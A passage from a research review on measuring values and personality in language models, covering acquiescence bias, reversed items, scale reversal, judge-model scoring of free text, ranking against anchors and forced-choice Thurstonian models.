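A strong shared personality is unlikely to explain the bias, because the models' content scores clustered near the midpoint. Otherwise, similar personalities across all the models could have explained these high percentages, since they describe differences between models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for every item weakened the correlations but didn't change their sign.

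Some models leaned toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom, so the bias isn't simply acquiescence. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.48 on an index that covered both personality and risk. The average person scored 0.09.

The results also weaken a common argument for trusting questionnaires, that models answer items about the same trait consistently. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, consistency fell as the share of reversed items rose (r = −.95). On instruments with few or no reversals, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, reached .85 to .96, which researchers would normally consider good. On balanced instruments, it fell to around zero or below. None of the 29 instruments measures values, but the Portrait Values Questionnaire has the same one-directional design that made consistency misleading here.

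### Do models prefer "no"?

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models for the human tendency to agree: GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered about 38,000 question variations from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The questions asked for judgments about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid, rather than about the models' own values.

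Each question came in five phrasings. The neutral one offered two labels for a clause, such as "valid" and "void". Three others asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is, and whether the model disagrees. The fifth used the wording "don't you agree" that it is valid. If models tended to agree as people do, they would choose "valid" more often when asked to agree that the clause is valid.

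In English, the opposite happened. All five models chose the second option more often once it became a "no". These answers increased by 31% to 203% with the plain yes/no question and by 29% to 187% with the "agree" question. The study concludes that models lean toward the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, unlike people, who lean toward agreeing. It found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

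The claim that the meaning of "no" doesn't matter is less secure. It depends on the "disagree" question, for which the study compares how often models answered "no" with how often they chose the second option under the neutral phrasing. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option under the neutral phrasing.

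The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a balanced pair, so the published counts allow a direct check. If a model is consistent, its two percentages of "yes" answers add up to 100 and average 50. A higher average means a bias toward "yes". These are the English results:

| Model | "Yes" when asked if it agrees | "Yes" when asked if it disagrees | Average minus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +13 |
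| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 |

On this index, four of the five models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o leans neither way. All five lean toward "yes" in the Polish counts, while their leans in the German counts range from −7 to +17.

The two comparisons may disagree because the neutral phrasing always listed the same option first. Both the "agree" and "disagree" questions moved answers away from that option, so a preference for the first option in a neutral question could explain the extra "no" answers. The index could be misleading too, since a model that usually answers "yes" and overlooks the "dis" in "disagree" would also seem biased toward "yes".

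*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". Researchers therefore need to measure the direction of the bias in each model they study rather than assume it matches the direction in humans.

### Numbers, positions and labels

A model may also prefer high numbers or the last option in a list, whatever those options mean. Researchers test for this by reversing the scale, so that 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", and then converting the answers back. This is different from reversing the statement. Suppose the bias of +1.0 in the first example consists of 0.6 from a preference for agreeing and 0.4 from a preference for high numbers. After conversion, the average ratings would be:

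| | Statement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 means agreement | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 means agreement | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Averaging over the two scales gives the statement a rating of 4.6. This removes the preference for high numbers but not the preference for agreeing, so the rating is still 0.6 above the 4.0 that the statement's content alone would give. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* averages its questionnaire scores this way, so any preference for agreeing remains in them. Half the difference between the ratings of the statement and its reversal is 0.5 in both rows, so subtracting the reversed statement's rating removes both biases.

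Reversing the response scale can change a model's answers substantially. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it shifted the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to one point on a six-point scale.

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six open models a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care and loyalty. Three models failed a check based on two control items, and some models had average scores close to those of Norwegians even though they answered the control items incoherently. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing the check with the normal scale but only 30% with the reversed one, which suggests it was following the digits rather than their meaning.

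Gemma 4 passed with both scales, but reversing the scale still cut its squared distance from the average Norwegian profile by 48%, from 5.42 to 2.80. That is about as much as steering the model with a description of a typical Nordic respondent, which cut the distance by 44%, from 3.65 to 2.05, when Andersen and Dichas averaged over both scales.

The persona also made at least one model start responding to the content of the questions, so steering can change response style as well as the profile.

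Researchers disagree about whether the labels or the positions of the options affect a model's answers more. *GYROval* (2026) reviews evidence that models favor certain labels, such as "A", more than certain positions. But Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3-8B favored the second option in dilemmas between two values. The model kept only 52% of its value choices when they changed the order of the options, compared with about 87% when they changed only the labels. Averaging answers over different orders and labels helps in either case. *QSTN* (2025) provides software that reorders and relabels the options automatically.

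Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal these problems. In the study by Du and colleagues, Mistral-7B gave identical answers to the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire across ten runs. After minor changes to the prompts, its answers matched the originals only 21% of the time.

### Do a model's values correlate as people's do?

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that rates one value highly also rates compatible values highly and conflicting values lower. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, answered the 57-item questionnaire 300 times for each combination of five prompts and two randomness settings. The researchers correlated the 19 values across runs, mapped them with multidimensional scaling, and compared each map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. In the table, 0 would mean a perfect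 match.

| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions | Mismatch with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic | An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Persona | A short character description written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | "Answer as a person that is", followed by a value | 0.10–0.23 |

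The value anchor steers a model by naming one value in the prompt. The named value scored highest, followed by its neighbors on the circle of values, and scores fell with distance in a smooth wave in five of the six models. Since each prompt named only one value, the rest of the pattern came from the model.

The basic prompt may have done badly simply because models gave nearly the same answers in every run, which left little variation to correlate. The value anchors created variation by design.

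Rozen and colleagues centered the ratings when they ranked the values, but they don't mention centering when they describe the correlations. Using raw ratings for the correlations would fit GESIS's advice for this kind of analysis. However, the match with the human map doesn't rule out an agreement bias that varies from run to run. If all the values have equal variance, the bias in the earlier acquiescence example turns every correlation r into (r + 0.5)/1.5. The correlations keep their order and relative spacing, so the map could look much the same.

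The wave doesn't show whether steering raised all 19 values, because the researchers plotted it with the named value set to zero in every profile. This shows how far the other values fell below the named one but hides any general rise. The experiment is good evidence that naming a value changes a model's priorities on a questionnaire, but it can't show how much of the raw gain comes from agreement bias.

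*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026), a follow-up, used similar prompts with seven models and the 40-item questionnaire. Similarity to the human map averaged about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It was highest when the simulated population included unsteered runs to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value. The main text doesn't mention centering.

### From ratings to prose

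Researchers can't simply subtract an agreement bias measured on a questionnaire from a judge's score for free text. A model writing advice about a sick parent has no rating scale or yes/no question to answer, so a preference for high numbers or "yes" doesn't apply. The judge may score the text higher because it is longer, warmer or uses more moral vocabulary, but a model that writes this way could still choose the middle of every scale on a questionnaire.

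There is also direct evidence that models' questionnaire scores carry over poorly to other measures of their values. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked each model's values similarly, with an average correlation of .74. As mentioned earlier, the correlation between questionnaire scores and the probabilities that the models gave to value-laden replies was much lower, at about .3. Some of this gap could come from the difference in methods, but people's questionnaire scores did predict which of the same replies they identified with.

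A single correction wouldn't close the gap between the questionnaire scores and the values expressed in replies. For all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power ranked higher in the replies than on the 40-item questionnaire, but most other values ranked higher for some models and lower for others. The questionnaire items also make it obvious which value they measure, and the models answered disguised versions less consistently. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire scores in human-like ways but had no such effect on the replies, so steering that works on a questionnaire may leave a model's writing unchanged.

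Even among tests with fixed answers, a model's bias on one test is a poor guide to its bias on another. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within questionnaires than between questionnaires and behavioral tasks.

The logic of balanced items is still useful for scoring text. A researcher could ask a judge model to score two pieces of advice for benevolence, one that warmly recommends studying instead of helping a friend, and one that curtly recommends helping the friend. If the judge scores the first higher, it is scoring the tone.

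## Scoring values in free text

Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend move house the day before a work deadline. A model answers that it is lovely to want to be there for her, but that the report matters for the user's career, so the user should finish it tonight and offer to help her unpack next week. A judge model could report that benevolence is present, because the reply mentions the friend's needs, that the reply supports benevolence fairly warmly, or that the reply ranks it below achievement, because the advice is to finish the report.

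Only the way a response resolves that conflict shows which value takes priority. If steering doubles the number of kind words but the advice is still to spend the evening on the report, the judge will probably rate benevolence higher even though the priority hasn't changed.

### What a scorer reports

A scorer that reports only presence can mistake opposition for support. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* avoids this by splitting the judge's work into two steps. The judge first lists the Schwartz values it finds in a text. It then gives each one +1 if the text encourages acting on the value, −1 if the text discourages it, and 0 if the discussion is neutral. "You don't owe your brother anything" would probably count as benevolence with a score of −1. (The judge that Zhang and colleagues used also scores a reply's attitude toward a value separately.)

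A value that the judge doesn't find gets no score, which is different from a low score. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a scorer that confused the two. A language model inferred people's values from casual conversations, and gave one participant 2 out of 6 for caring about a secure and stable country, although he had answered 5 on the questionnaire. The subject had never come up in his conversations. Similarly, we can't infer how much weight a model gives to family from a reply about train times that doesn't mention family.

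Some scorers produce a ranking. The models in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* pick the three values that best fit a text, in order. Since there are only three places, steering can't raise all ten values at once on this measure. But the ranking reflects which values are most visible in the text. In the reply about the friend, benevolence could easily rank first, even though the advice favors achievement.

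### Longer replies contain more values

Presence scores also rise when a model simply writes more. If each sentence has a chance p of triggering a detector for some value, and sentences are independent, the chance that a reply of n sentences triggers it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a 10% chance of triggering a value detector, a three-sentence reply triggers it 27% of the time and a six-sentence reply 47% of the time. Detectors for ten such values would find an average of 2.7 values in the short reply and 4.7 in the long one, although the model writes the same kind of sentence in both. This may partly explain why Abbo and Belpaeme's classifier found more values after the model had replied.

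Centering doesn't solve the problem, because length affects common and rare values differently:

| Chance per sentence | Found in 3 sentences | Found in 6 sentences | Rise in points | Rise after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 5.5 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 46.9% | 19.8 | +5.7 |
| 40% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 16.9 | +2.9 |

A researcher who centered the scores for these three values would report that the rarest one had lost priority, even though the model had only written twice as much.

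### Word shares and length matching

One way to correct for length is to count the words associated with a value and divide by the total number of words in the text. Three benevolence words in a 60-word reply and six in a 120-word reply both give a share of 5%, so the longer reply doesn't score higher just because it is longer. Ponizovskiy and colleagues published a dictionary for Schwartz's values in 2020, which makes these words easy to count.

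Word counts miss context, though. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, give the example of a diary entry in which a child finds some money, hands it to a police officer, and later mentions a friendly classmate whose goal is to become a pilot. The dictionary counts "money" toward power, "friendly" toward benevolence and "goal" toward self-direction, although the friendliness and the goal are the classmate's. It also misses the child's pleasure at a teacher's praise, which expresses achievement without any of the listed words.

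The example comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but the same thing can happen with advice. "Skip the revision tonight and go to her" puts a friend ahead of an exam and may contain no value words. Using word shares also doesn't remove a general rise across values, because steering that makes the writing denser in moral vocabulary can raise the shares for benevolence, security and tradition together.

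The other common remedy is to compare replies of similar length. A researcher can ask for short answers, but under a 100-word limit one reply may still have 40 words and another 100. Cutting long replies can remove the recommendation, which often comes at the end. Comparing only pairs that already match in length may exclude the replies that steering changed most.

Extra length may also sometimes result from the values being scored. A model that gives other people more weight might write more because it considers more of them, and matching responses by length would hide part of that change. Reporting the scores with and without matching lets readers see how much the results depend on length.

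### Turning text into scored statements

Ye and colleagues' own method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, scores whole statements instead of words. It has four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into chunks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each chunk into short statements about the author's outlook, called perceptions. One from the diary is "Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer."
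2. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned for this task, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value. If the probability is 50% or less, the statement gets no score for that value.
3. For a relevant statement, the score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. If ValueLlama needs more context to decide, the statement again gets no score.
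4. The scores for each value are averaged over all the statements that have one.

On 200 questionnaire items about values that were not in its training data, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time.

Averaging corrects for length quite well. If a reply contains statements that score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for benevolence, its average is 0.5. A reply twice as long with the same mixture also averages 0.5. Statements unrelated to benevolence don't lower the score, because the average excludes them.

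However, the average does not measure how much of the text concerns a value, so one supportive remark about benevolence can earn the same score as twenty. The extended version of the paper, *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024), gives the counts for 17 language models. ValueLlama scored far more statements for achievement (7,188) than for benevolence (653), but the share that were supportive was nearly the same (96% and 97%). Neither the counts nor the percentages show which value the models would choose if the two conflicted.

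The questions included many dilemmas, so the replies often contained a choice, but the method's scores can fail to show it. From the reply about the friend, the method might extract one statement that appreciates the wish to help and another that favors finishing the report, and score both near +1.

Benevolence scores also had little room to rise. They ranged from 0.87 to 1.0 across the 17 models, on a scale that ends at 1. Power scores ranged from −0.59 to 0.45, so an equally strong push toward power could produce a much larger increase in score.

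### What it found about earlier methods

Ye and colleagues compared their method with the ordinary questionnaire and with ValueBench on the same 17 models. ValueBench rewrites questionnaire items as requests for advice, such as "Should I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities?", and has a judge rate how far the answer leans toward "yes".

Ye and colleagues correlated the ten Schwartz values across models for each method. The questionnaire and ValueBench gave almost entirely positive correlations, even between values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. They attribute this to response bias, in which some models simply give higher ratings or more supportive answers than others. Their own method gave positive correlations between neighboring values and negative ones between distant values, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

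Centering did not make the two older methods' results match the theory. One reason may be that a model's questionnaire scores can be nearly the same for every value. On a scale from 0 to 1, an early version of Mistral-7B scored 0.83 on nine of the ten values and 0.79 on tradition. Subtracting the average leaves every score close to zero, so these answers don't show what priorities the model has, if any.

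The new method's better fit is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues suggest that learning how values relate to one another during training helps ValueLlama produce coherent scores. If so, part of the circle may come from the scorer rather than the 17 models. The method's scores also agree only weakly with the dictionary's. On 791 blogs written by people, correlations between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.00 to 0.14.

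Ye and colleagues also used the scores to predict which of two models was safer. Their method was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the questionnaire. But they applied it to the models' answers to prompts from the safety benchmark itself, an advantage the questionnaire didn't have.

The extended version describes the scores as already standardized because one external rater scores every model. Using one rater prevents differences in how models use a rating scale, but it can't separate style from priority if steering makes the text itself more supportive of every value it mentions. In a later project, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) return to frequency at one step. When two value names overlap in meaning, they keep the more frequent one because they take higher frequency to signify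 greater priority. That is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but the length calculation shows why it would be a poor way to score steering.

### Scorers have response styles too

An external scorer can have a response style too, because scoring a text means answering a question about it. The scorer can be strict or lenient, or tend to find certain values in every text.

People differ a lot in which values they see in a text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for the 19 narrower Schwartz values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts, after training and a short test. For each post, the researchers computed the rank correlation between two people's 19 ratings, so that a habit of giving high or low numbers would not affect the result. The average correlation was only 0.201 between people, and 0.165 between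 people and a GPT-4o model without special training.

These figures understate the agreement somewhat. Many posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each see one value in a post but choose different ones, they agree about the other 17 values, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If both see no values at all, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave it out.

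Even so, the disagreement is partly systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly people held a value predicted how readily they saw it in a post. Benevolence isn't among the eight, but individuals differed most from the average of the other raters on its two parts, caring and dependability, and on humility. The difference was 1.62 points for caring and 1.51 for dependability. It was 0.41 for personal security, though that may partly be because few people saw this value in any post.

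Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the 600 posts with the most agreement raised its correlation with individuals to 0.294, higher than people's correlation with one another. When the researchers also adjusted its predictions to each person's answers on 25 calibration questions, the correlation rose to 0.334. A trained judge can therefore represent a typical reader better than one human annotator does, but its scores still depend on a threshold for what counts as "expresses benevolence".

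Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, show how much the threshold can matter. They collected 588 morals that people had written for 14 story summaries in 14 languages, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for the same stories. The same two models then acted as judges and marked which of the ten Schwartz values each moral expressed. This is the share of morals in which each judge found no value at all:

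| Judge | Morals by people | Morals by models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% | 33.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% | 4.7 points |

Both judges found the models' morals more value-laden, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Gemini found values in nearly everything, which left little room for the models' morals to score higher. The same problem arises in a steering experiment, where a lenient judge could miss most of a general rise that a strict one would detect, even if the same judge scores both conditions.

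The order of the values was more stable. The two judges' rankings of how often each value appeared correlated at 0.867. They also agreed that, compared with people, the models overused common values such as security and benevolence and underused rarer ones such as power and hedonism. Morals are short by definition, so length has less room to explain these results than it would in a long reply. (Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's work, which may have widened the gap a little.)

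### Ranking a reply among fixed texts

If judges disagree about numbers but agree about order, it makes sense to ask them only to rank the texts. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value. Several language models either rated the texts from −10 to +10 or ranked them, and the researchers converted the rankings to the same scale.

| | Ratings | Rankings |
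|---|---|---|
| Average variance between judges on the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest judge | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips, where judges disagree on support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts scores higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

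The fall in variance means a typical spread of 1.4 points instead of 3.5. Some of the fall could come from the conversion, if it leaves more scores near the middle of the scale than direct ratings do. The drop in sign flips is better evidence because stretching or shrinking the scale can't change a sign, though a rate of 29% is still high. The human labels come from ValueNet, whose limits are described above.

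Kim and colleagues score a new reply by ranking it among anchors, texts whose scores they have already fixed. For benevolence, an anchor about rescuing people from concentration camps has a score of +8.5, and one about not helping an old lady up has a score of −7.5. A judge sees the reply with five anchors spread across the scale and orders all six texts from most supportive of the value to most opposed. It does this three times with different anchors.

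A Plackett–Luce model then turns the rankings into a score. It treats each ranking as a series of picks, in which the chance of picking a text next depends on its intensity θ compared with all the texts that remain:

chance of picking text i = exp(θᵢ) / (sum of exp(θ) over the remaining texts)

The probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of its picks. The anchors' intensities are fixed, so only the reply's intensity is unknown. Its estimate is the intensity that makes the observed rankings most probable.

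With two anchors, at 1 and −1, a reply with an intensity of 0 would come first 24% of the time, and one with an intensity of 2 would come first 71% of the time. If the judge puts the reply first in every ranking, a higher intensity always fits better, so there is no best estimate. Kim and colleagues therefore cap the score at the highest anchor the reply was ranked against, which creates another ceiling.

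The anchor scores match human judgment fairly well. When people chose which of two texts expressed a value more strongly, their choices matched the scores 85.3% of the time. The scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

### Why a general rise survives the ranking

Ranking removes the effect of how a judge uses the scale, because a lenient judge is lenient toward the anchors too. One judge might score all six texts 8 or 9 and another might score them 3 or 4, but both can put them in the same order.

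The method does not correct for a general rise in how strongly a text expresses values. It ranks several texts on one value at a time, whereas a priority is an order of several values within one model. Suppose an unsteered reply ranks fourth of six on benevolence, achievement, security and stimulation. After steering, the reply includes a warm sentence about each and ranks second on all four. All four scores can rise together because the procedure does not require one value's score to fall when another's rises.

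Tone and length can have the same effect. The published examples of anchors are short phrases, while the replies can be up to 100 words long and include reasons. If a judge favors explicit reasoning, the reply has an advantage over the anchors on every value.

A researcher could score a reply on all ten values and then center the profile, but the average used for centering would mix different units. Kim and colleagues set the scale for each value separately, based on the spread of its own 10,000 texts, so one point of benevolence may not equal one point of power.

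### Steering up is not the mirror image of steering down

Kim and colleagues used the method to steer ten models on 500 questions. Each prompt described a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 values, duties or rights. They measured how far the score for that value moved from its score in the unsteered reply.

Scores for Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed the most, including large drops in benevolence and universalism. Qwen3 and gpt-oss followed positive instructions but responded only weakly to negative ones. In Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scores for values such as benevolence barely changed even when the models were prompted to reject those values strongly.

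Models can behave differently and still get similar scores. In one example, the prompt described someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and asked whether to give up a luxury for a charity. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the role. Phi-4 suggested dividing the money. Qwen3 donated the money, but explained that its values required it to act against the interests of people it cared about. A single intensity score for Qwen3's response has to combine a benevolent-sounding choice with a reason that doesn't sound benevolent.

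The effect of steering also differed by value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism rose when the model was prompted to express more of it, but was hard to lower. Security mostly fell, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its high starting point. Researchers who steered only upward would conclude that security is hard to steer, when it may just have started too high to rise further.

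Changing the models' activations worked less well than prompting. Kim and colleagues tried steering vectors on Qwen3-32B at strengths from −10 to +10, and even the largest effects gave only limited control.

These results cover only the targeted value, so they don't show whether the other values rose with it. The prompts that set five values at once are more informative. The value described as strongly held dominated the result, and those described as rejected mostly weakened without reversing. When universalism was the strongly held value, conformity could fall even though the prompt was meant to increase it slightly. A general rise in all values can't explain this fall, so at least some of the change in the text was a real trade-off between values.

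## Tests that make the model choose between values

A judge can score a reply high on both benevolence and achievement. A forced choice prevents this because the model can pick only one option. For example, a researcher might describe a friend who needs help the night before the user's exam, then ask the model to choose between the replies "Go and help her" and "Stay home and study". If steering makes both replies more attractive by the same amount, the choice stays the same.

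Suppose each option has an appeal, u, and the model picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

How often the model picks one option over the other depends only on the difference between their appeals. If helping has an appeal of 2 and studying has an appeal of 1.5, the model picks helping 62% of the time. Adding 1 to both appeals leaves the rate at 62%, while adding 1 to helping alone raises it to 82%.

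Centering performs a similar subtraction, but only after the model or a judge has given ratings that can't go above the top of the scale. In a forced choice, the comparison comes first, so two strong values don't get squeezed together at 6. (A model that already picks benevolence 98% of the time still has little room to rise.)

### The neutral-option problem

A general rise in the appeal of value-laden text cancels out only if both options express values, and do so equally strongly. Suppose steering makes a model more likely to choose value-laden text of any kind, adding 1 to the appeal of every value-laden option and leaving the neutral option's appeal at 1.5.

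| Options | First option chosen before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence or achievement | 62% | 62% |
| Benevolence or neutral | 62% | 82% |
| Achievement or neutral | 50% | 73% |

A researcher who used only neutral alternatives would report success for every value they tried, including benevolence and achievement. The test that Abootorabi and colleagues used has this weakness because it pairs a value-laden answer with a neutral one.

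Weakly worded alternatives cause a milder version of the same problem. If the achievement option expresses its value half as strongly and gains only 0.5, the model chooses benevolence 73% of the time instead of 62%, even though its priorities haven't changed. Researchers should check how strongly each option expresses its value before running the test.

### Pairs, best–worst sets and dilemmas

The simplest design compares every value with every other. Ten values make 45 pairs, or 90 questions if the model sees each pair in both orders. The formula above can also estimate the values' relative strengths from the model's choices. If a model picks benevolence over achievement 73% of the time, the gap in strength is 1.0, and if it picks achievement over power 62% of the time, the gap is 0.5. These gaps add up to 1.5, so the model should pick benevolence over power 82% of the time. If it does so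 only 55% of the time, a single strength per value doesn't describe its choices, perhaps because the options in one pair were badly matched.

In best–worst scaling, respondents see several values at once and pick the most important and the least important. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere gave this task to 404 members of an Australian consumer panel and the Schwartz Value Survey to another 202. Each option combined three items for one value, such as "Successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement. Respondents saw 11 sets, and in one version of the design each value appeared six times. To score a value, the number of times a person picked it as least important is subtracted from the number of times they picked it as most important, and the result is divided by the number of times it appeared. A value picked as most important four times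 and never as least important in six appearances scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all scored 4.36 on the ratings. Their best–worst scores differed slightly, from 0.06 for security to 0.18 for self-direction. When mapped, the best–worst scores also matched the order of values in Schwartz's circle more closely than the ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.99 against 0.73. But this comparison favors the best–worst method, because Lee and colleagues mapped uncentered ratings, and best–worst scores are ipsative, which can itself make a circle clearer.

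Centering did about as well as best–worst scoring when the researchers compared the values with 20 everyday behaviors. Uncentered ratings gave 55 significant correlations with behaviors that belong to unrelated values. That number fell to seven when the researchers controlled for each person's averages, and the best–worst scores gave eight. The best–worst questionnaire took people 12 minutes less, but that matters little when the respondent is a language model.

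A dilemma sets two values against each other in a concrete situation, which makes it harder for a model to answer from a general idea of which values sound good. It works as a forced choice only if the researcher scores which value the model chose. CFProbe uses such dilemmas, but its judge rates each value separately, so a single response can raise both scores.

### Do choices resist response style in models?

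*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* comes closest to a direct test, though it measures personality instead of values. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 50 invented personas with known Big Five scores. Each model rated 60 statements as each persona, once with instructions to be honest and once to make the best possible impression. The second instruction moved scores on all five traits in the desirable direction in every model.

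The personas then compared the same statements in 30 pairs, using a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". The researchers paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. The instruction to impress now had a much smaller effect in every model, often close to zero, although some models' answers still shifted noticeably.

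The paired format recovered the personas' true scores less accurately than ratings did, but most correlations with those scores stayed above 0.5. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from having fewer answers, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

The statements in each pair must be equally desirable, because otherwise a model biased toward flattering answers can pick the one that sounds better. Matching them is harder for values than for personality, since a statement about helping friends will usually sound better than one about controlling people. A steering test needs options that are equally desirable and express their values equally strongly.

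In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate 120 personality statements and also rank them in blocks of three. Both formats gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness. The ratings for those two traits were nearly identical, but the rankings put conscientiousness clearly ahead in most models. This study matched statements for desirability more loosely, allowing those in a block to differ by up to two points on a ten-point scale.

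The study also reports higher consistency for rankings (0.78 to 0.93) than for ratings (0.33 to 0.85), but the two figures measure different things. The rating index compares ordinary items with reversed ones, so agreement bias lowers it. The ranking index measures how often a model ranks two statements the same way when the researchers present the block in all six possible orders. It counts the more common ranking, so it can't fall below 0.5. A model that ranked statements purely by position would score exactly 0.5, and one that ranked at random would average about 0.66. The models scored higher than both, but this doesn't show that rankings are more reliable than ratings.

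### Scores that compare respondents

Counting choices gives ipsative scores, so a respondent who holds every value strongly can get the same profile as one who holds them all weakly. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, avoid this by modeling how people choose. They build on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's idea, from 1927, that each option has an unobserved appeal and people pick the one with the greater appeal. The appeal of statement i is

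t_i = μ_i + λ_i·η_a + ε_i

Here η_a is the respondent's level on value a, which the statement measures, and μ_i is the statement's average appeal. The loading λ_i shows how much the appeal depends on the value, and ε_i is random variation with variance ψ_i². If statement k measures value b, then

P(i over k) = Φ((μ_i − μ_k + λ_i·η_a − λ_k·η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

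Suppose two statements have the same average appeal, and each has a loading of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so the denominator is 1. On a scale where 0 is average, respondent X scores 1.5 on benevolence and 1.0 on achievement, and respondent Y scores −0.5 and −1.0. A reversed statement has a loading of −1.

| First statement | Second statement | Choice depends on | X picks the first | Y picks the first |
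|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping friends matters to me | Success matters to me | Benevolence minus achievement | 69% | 69% |
| Helping friends matters to me | Success matters little to me | Benevolence plus achievement | 99% | 7% |

X and Y give the same result on the first pair, because benevolence leads achievement by 0.5 in both. The second pair easily distinguishes them. For X, the two percentages correspond to a difference of 0.5 and a sum of 2.5, which together give the original 1.5 for benevolence and 1.0 for achievement.

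In simulations by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares with two uncorrelated traits, the estimated scores correlated with the true ones at about 0.6 when all the statements were ordinary. When half of the pairs contained a reversed statement, the correlation was about 0.87 with 12 pairs and 0.92 with 24. Reversed statements mattered less with five traits, where they raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.89.

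Their follow-up, *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (2012), applied the model to 610 people who had rated statements about 16 workplace traits and also chosen between statements. The researchers standardized the scores for each trait, then averaged each person's 16 scores. Averages based on counting choices ranged only from −0.13 to 0.12, because a high score on one trait forces low scores on others. Averages from the Thurstonian model ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, much closer to the range for ratings (−1.56 to 1.44). This questionnaire had no reversed statements, so the model probably relied on differences in loadings and on correlations between the traits.

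The equation also makes the matching condition for steering precise. If steering raises a model's level on every value by c, the numerator changes by (λ_i − λ_k)·c, which is zero when the loadings are equal. A neutral option has a loading of zero, so the full effect of the value-laden option remains. With a reversed statement, the two effects add.

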